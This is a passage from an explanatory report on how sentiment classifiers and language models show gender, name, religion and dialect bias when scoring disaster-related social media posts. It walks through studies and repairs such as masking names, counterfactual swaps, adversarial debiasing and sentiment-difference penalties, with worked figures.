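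The researchers then had one model choose among the survey's seven emotions and compared its answers with the emotions people had reported. In the role of a man, it identified 93% of the anger events, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. In the role of a woman, it identified 49% of the anger events and 98% of the sad events, but it also labeled many other events sad, so only 46% of its "sadness" answers were correct.

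Suppose 100 men and 100 women write angry posts about late relief, and an office adds each writer's gender to the prompt. At these rates the model would label 93 of the men's posts and 49 of the women's as angry, and the office might conclude that nearly twice as many men as women were angry.

The experiment probably exaggerates the risk for ordinary sentiment scoring. One of the prompts told the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which encourages stereotyped answers. Judging a post by a woman is also a different task from answering as if one were a woman. All the models date from 2023, so the figures don't describe the models an office would use in late 2026.

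Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the pattern reflects stereotypes rather than people's real experiences. The survey only partly supports this. Every respondent was asked about the same seven emotions, so the results can't show whether men or women get angry more often, but they do show that the model misread many of the events. An office can avoid the clearest version of the problem by leaving the writer's gender out of the prompt.

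### Newer tests of names, religion and gender words

Two studies from late 2026 test language models for group bias without asking them to score sentiment. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) gave models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and asked which of two names fitted best. The abstract mentions 300,000 responses from six models, but the results cover five models with 60,000 responses each.

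The order of the names mattered most. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Gender had the next largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. On average the models favored names that were female, older, more popular and more typical of white Americans, although two of the five slightly favored names less typical of white Americans.

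Some of these choices are reasonable, since a name popular in the 1980s suits someone turning 45. But none of them shows how a model would score a post. A model could fill a blank with "Emily" more often than "Shaniqua" and still give the two names the same sentiment score, or choose them equally often and score them differently.

*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) uses Reddit posts to test six systems in four languages for stereotypes about gender, race and religion. Religion scored highest in every combination of system and language, so an audit limited to gender could miss the largest problem. The scores measure the strength of a preference but not its direction, so a system that favoured Christians could get the same score as one that favoured Muslims.

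Tests that do use sentiment scores tend to cover smaller or older classifiers. In *Empirical evaluation of social bias in text classification system*, Benatallah, Gaci and colleagues (2024) swapped terms for gender, race and religion in the text given to 11 freely available text classifiers and three commercial sentiment models, and report a strong tendency towards bias. Religion is hard to test cleanly, however. For example, one religion pair from *BTC-SAM* changes "biryani" to "soup" but changes no religious word.

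*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. GPT-4o judged persuasive language in 19 categories, and the researchers repeated the judging after replacing words like "man" and "woman" with neutral ones like "human". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments. It would still be 1 if the gender words had raised every category by the same amount, so ruling that out would require the average change in score.

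### Gender words after the Morocco earthquake

*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis* (Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova, 2025) compared five sentiment tools on 10,053 posts from the morning after the September 2023 earthquake in Morocco. The tools included Microsoft's Azure service and the neural network RoBERTa.

They began with invented sentences of the form "My aunt is in an earthquake". The table shows the probability each tool gave that the sentence was negative.

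| Person in the earthquake | Azure | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Uncle | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Sister | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Brother | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Mother | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Father | 0.88 | 0.59 |

RoBERTa labelled the sentence about the aunt negative and the one about the uncle neutral. The gaps varied in direction and size, so a test using only "mother" and "father" would have found no bias in Azure.

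For the real posts, the researchers had GPT-3.5 find gender words and write two versions of each post, one with the opposite gender and one with neutral words. Their index takes the differences in the three label probabilities between the original and the neutral version, and between the swapped and the neutral version, and adds them up, so it can range from 0 to 4. Azure averaged 0.184 and RoBERTa 0.072. An index of 0.184 could mean that about 0.05 of the probability moved from one label to another in each comparison, which would rarely change a label.

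Only 137 of the posts contained a gender word, so even if all of them had changed label, the share of negative posts would have moved by at most 1.4 percentage points. This is evidence that gender words can hardly affect a mood index in such a collection, whatever their effect on individual posts. The test left out personal names, and a search for the English word "earthquake" would have missed most Moroccans writing in Arabic or French.

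VADER had almost no gender gap because it labelled every post neutral. An overall score normally decides the label, but the study used the proportions of positive, neutral and negative text that VADER also reports, treating them as probabilities. This probably caused the neutral labels, since most words in most posts are neutral.

### When a biased classifier measures bias

Researchers also use sentiment classifiers to test whether a language model writes more warmly about some groups than others. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue "My friend is a baker, and we..." 1,000 times, then did the same with "accountant". Google's sentiment service scored the continuations about bakers as more positive.

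The difficulty is that the classifier may react to the word "accountant" itself:

measured gap = gap in the writing + gap in the classifier

Suppose a model writes equally warm texts about both jobs, with a true score of 0.60, but the classifier subtracts 0.03 from any text containing "accountant". The test would then show a gap of 0.03 even though the model treats the jobs equally. If the model wrote slightly warmer texts about accountants, the same classifier could hide the difference.

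This matters most when the measured gaps are small. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote about women scored 0.14 for sentiment and those about men 0.11, on a scale from −1 to +1. Audits have found average gaps of about that size in sentiment tools themselves. The study reports few notable differences between groups, which is a sensible reading of such figures.

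Huang and colleagues recognised that a classifier's own associations could affect the results, so they used three classifiers: Google's service, one based on BERT, and a simple count of positive and negative words. The word count isn't affected by a name or job that isn't on its list. It is also less accurate, scoring 69.6% on a standard test compared with 92.7% for BERT, and its scores correlated less closely with human ratings (0.67 compared with 0.79). A gap that appears with all three is unlikely to come from one classifier's associations.

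In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) had six commercial models describe 50 demographic groups to different audiences, and scored the descriptions for negative sentiment with RoBERTa. Either the system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives a model) or the user named the audience. For each described group, they calculated the range of scores across audiences, then averaged the ranges over all groups. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average range was 0.335 larger when the system prompt named the audience than when the user did.

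The researchers acknowledge that RoBERTa has biases but argue that these affect all conditions similarly. The argument works for the name of the described group, because every text about centrists contains the word "centrist" and its effect on the score largely cancels when the researchers compare audiences. It works less well for words that vary with the audience. One model, told that its user was Christian, wrote about God's design for relationships, and RoBERTa may react to religious words. A classifier that exaggerates strong feeling would also widen the larger range more than the smaller one.

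Even so, a difference of 0.335 is far larger than the usual effect of a group word, and the texts themselves differed. When the system prompt said the user was a socialist, Claude accused centrists of protecting inequality. When the user stated the same politics directly, Claude described centrists neutrally.

Researchers can measure the classifier's contribution directly by changing "accountant" to "baker" in the finished texts and scoring them again. The rest of the text stays the same, so any change in score comes from the classifier. They can then subtract that change from the original gap. Researchers applied the same logic in the test of GPT-4o on persuasive language, neutralising gender words after the texts were finished.

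### Masking the name in a disaster post

The simplest repair for mention bias is to hide names from the classifier. For example, an invented hurricane post might read, "Maria took our roof. Ebony is upstairs at 12 Elm Street with the baby and the water is rising."

1. A program that finds names marks "Maria", "Ebony" and "Elm".
2. The office leaves "Maria" because it is the hurricane, leaves "Elm" because it is part of the address, and replaces "Ebony" with "someone".
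3. The classifier scores the masked post.
4. Staff read the original post, since rescuers need to know whom to look for.

Suppose staff read only posts with a negativity score of at least 0.60.

| Version | Invented score | Do staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ebony is upstairs | 0.57 | No |
| Amanda is upstairs | 0.62 | Yes |
| Someone is upstairs | 0.59 | No |

Masking removes the gap between Ebony and Amanda, but in this case nobody would read either post unless the office also lowered its cut-off, to 0.55 for example, and accepted having more posts to read.

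The repair also depends on finding the names. If the program finds 95% of names like Amanda but only 80% of names like Ebony, the average scores become 0.592 and 0.586. The gap falls from 0.05 to about 0.006, but one in five posts about someone with a name like Ebony still gets the old, lower score.

In *Contrastive Clustering*, Mowery (2021) tested a broader form of masking on Reddit sentences about COVID-19. The method hides words that seem to be the subject of strong feeling rather than an expression of it. For each word, Mowery used ready-made classifiers to estimate how often sentences containing it were angry or negative, and also estimated how often they belonged to a particular topic. If "ventilators" appeared in negative sentences 40% of the time and in one topic 70% of the time, the method would replace it with "it". A word like "liar", which is linked more strongly to anger than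 to any topic, would stay. A final step adjusted the decision for each word to better match the decisions for words with similar meanings.

People had labelled 9,169 of the sentences, so Mowery could measure both what the masking improved and what it made worse. The second and third rows give the average over four versions of the masking.

| Measure for anger | Labelled by people | Before masking | After masking |
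|---|---|---|---|
| Share of angry sentences, general discussion | 26.3% | 46.8% | 17.2% |
| F1, all sentences | – | 0.672 | 0.652 |
| F1, 199 sentences prone to bias | – | 0.292 | 0.447 |

Masking turned an overestimate of about 20 points into an underestimate of about nine. It brought the estimate closer to the human labels for 20 of the 21 topics. For negative sentiment, F1 likewise fell by 0.033 on all sentences and rose by 0.103 on the bias-prone ones.

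The gain on the 199 sentences is less impressive than it looks. A biased reader might call these sentences angry, but the labellers did not, so a program that never answered "angry" would get them all right. Any repair that makes the classifier less likely to answer "angry" will therefore improve this score. If none of the 199 was angry, the F1 scores imply that the classifier classified about 41% correctly before masking and about 81% after.

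Mowery's method also masks many words unrelated to social groups, such as "virus" and "quarantine". The results are therefore stronger evidence for masking topic words in a disaster than for masking names to make scores fairer.

### Training or scoring with swapped copies

Swapping group words keeps the sentence intact and avoids the information loss of masking. Before training, a developer copies every labelled post, changes the group word in the copy, and keeps the label. Suppose 30 of 40 training posts containing "he" are negative, but only 20 of 40 containing "she" are. A word-counting classifier would treat "he" as the more negative word. Once the developer adds the swapped copies, each word appears in 80 posts, 50 of them negative, so the classifier would score the two words the same.

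Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lu and colleagues, who found that this method preserved a language model's performance much better than altering its word vectors did. That study was about gender stereotypes in occupations, so it doesn't show how much the method narrows sentiment gaps.

The method swaps only the words on the developer's list. If the list has "he" and "she" but not "aunt" and "uncle", a gap like Azure's could remain. A model trained on general text before the labelled posts may keep associations that a few thousand swapped copies don't outweigh. Some swaps also produce nonsense, as they do in bias tests.

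Yeganegi and colleagues avoid retraining by swapping words when they score a post. They average the scores of the original, the opposite-gender version and the neutral version, which works even with a commercial service whose inner workings are secret. For SentimentR, a word-list tool, the results for one set of sentences were:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| My daughter is in an earthquake | 0.04 |
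| My son is in an earthquake | −0.20 |
| My child is in an earthquake | 0.04 |
| Average of the three | −0.04 |

Posts about a son and a daughter now get the same average score, −0.04. That score counts as neutral, which is wrong in both cases, since having a child in an earthquake is clearly bad news. The researchers had no human labels for the posts, so they could not measure how the repair affected accuracy. The repair adds little computing, since only 137 of the 10,053 posts needed three scores.

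### Removing associations from word vectors

A repair can also target the word vectors through which names acquire feeling values. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the aim with a toxicity classifier that accepts "I am American" but flags "I am Mexican". Sweeney and Najafian (2020), in *Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning*, set out to weaken the positive or negative associations in the vectors of such words. Adversarial learning trains two programs against each other:

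1. One program changes the vectors a little.
2. A second program, the adversary, tries to recover the unwanted information from the changed vectors, for example whether a group word leans positive or negative.
3. The first program adjusts its changes to make the adversary fail, while keeping the vectors useful for their original purpose.
4. The two repeat this until the adversary does no better than guessing.

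The comparison by ConceptNet showed that word vectors can lose some of these associations without losing accuracy, but it did not include adversarial learning.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg tried to remove information about writers' demographics from the numbers that text classifiers compute internally. They used an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict the demographics from those numbers, and its accuracy fell to chance during training. A new classifier trained afterwards on the same numbers could still recover the demographics, so an adversary's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

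For example, suppose each name's vector has two numbers, and both tend to be high for one group. The adversary relies on the first number, so the training scrambles it, and the adversary fails. A new classifier can still learn to identify the group from the second. A developer should therefore test the cleaned vectors with several fresh classifiers, and then test the sentiment scores.

The repair is also better suited to older programs than to BERT and prompted language models, which have no single vector for "Mexican" that a developer could correct.

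### Penalising differences in tone

Huang and colleagues built the repair into training. Their aim was to make a language model write with similar sentiment whichever country, job or name appeared in the prompt. They first trained the model normally, then trained a small sentiment classifier on the model's internal numbers. In the last stage, they took training texts that contained a relevant word, swapped it, and minimised

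total = error in predicting the next word + λ × difference between the two versions

The difference is the distance between what the small classifier computes for the original and the swapped version, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

The researchers measured the improvement using human ratings of 50 continuations for each of several openings. They compared the distribution of ratings for each pair, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The gap between designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and the gap between Libya and Iceland roughly halved, from 0.291 to 0.155. With only 50 texts per group, chance alone could produce a gap of around 0.05, so the difference between the two jobs had more or less disappeared.

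The drawback was that the model wrote less about the subject. The table shows the occupation results for the model trained on news. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| λ | Continuations relevant to the opening | Continuations that mention the job | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| 100 | 10.8% | 4.5% | 17.7 |
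| 1,000 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |

Perplexity barely changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the loss. A model can write about accountants and bakers in the same tone by no longer writing about their jobs.

The repair is also circular in the way described earlier. Google's service labelled the texts that trained the small classifier, so the penalty equalises sentiment as measured by that service. If the service missed a sneer in texts about Libya, the training would do little to remove it.

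A developer could apply a similar penalty to a sentiment classifier by adding to its ordinary error λ times the difference between its scores for the Ebony and Amanda posts. If λ is very large, the classifier may learn to ignore anything that varies with the swapped words. Ignoring first names does little harm, but ignoring words like "injured" or "disabled" could remove information that a dispatcher needs.

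### Dialect errors and people who don't post

All four repairs start from a list of words or groups, or from words that a program can identify. None would help the Dublin resident who praises the people clearing the road as "deadly", because the post contains no name to hide or swap. A classifier with no name gap could still misread every such post.

Labelled posts from the community itself do help. In the earlier example of two towns with a true negative share of 30%, the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of other posts in one town and 15% in the other, so it reported 42% and 31.5%. It caught 70% of negative posts in both. If local readers label enough posts to estimate the error rates separately, the standard correction gives

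first town: (0.42 − 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.30

second town: (0.315 − 0.15) ÷ (0.70 − 0.15) = 0.30

The correction removes the false gap but changes only the totals. The classifier would still misjudge individual posts, so a dispatcher would need one retrained on the local labels. Neither the correction nor the retraining adds posts from streets without power.
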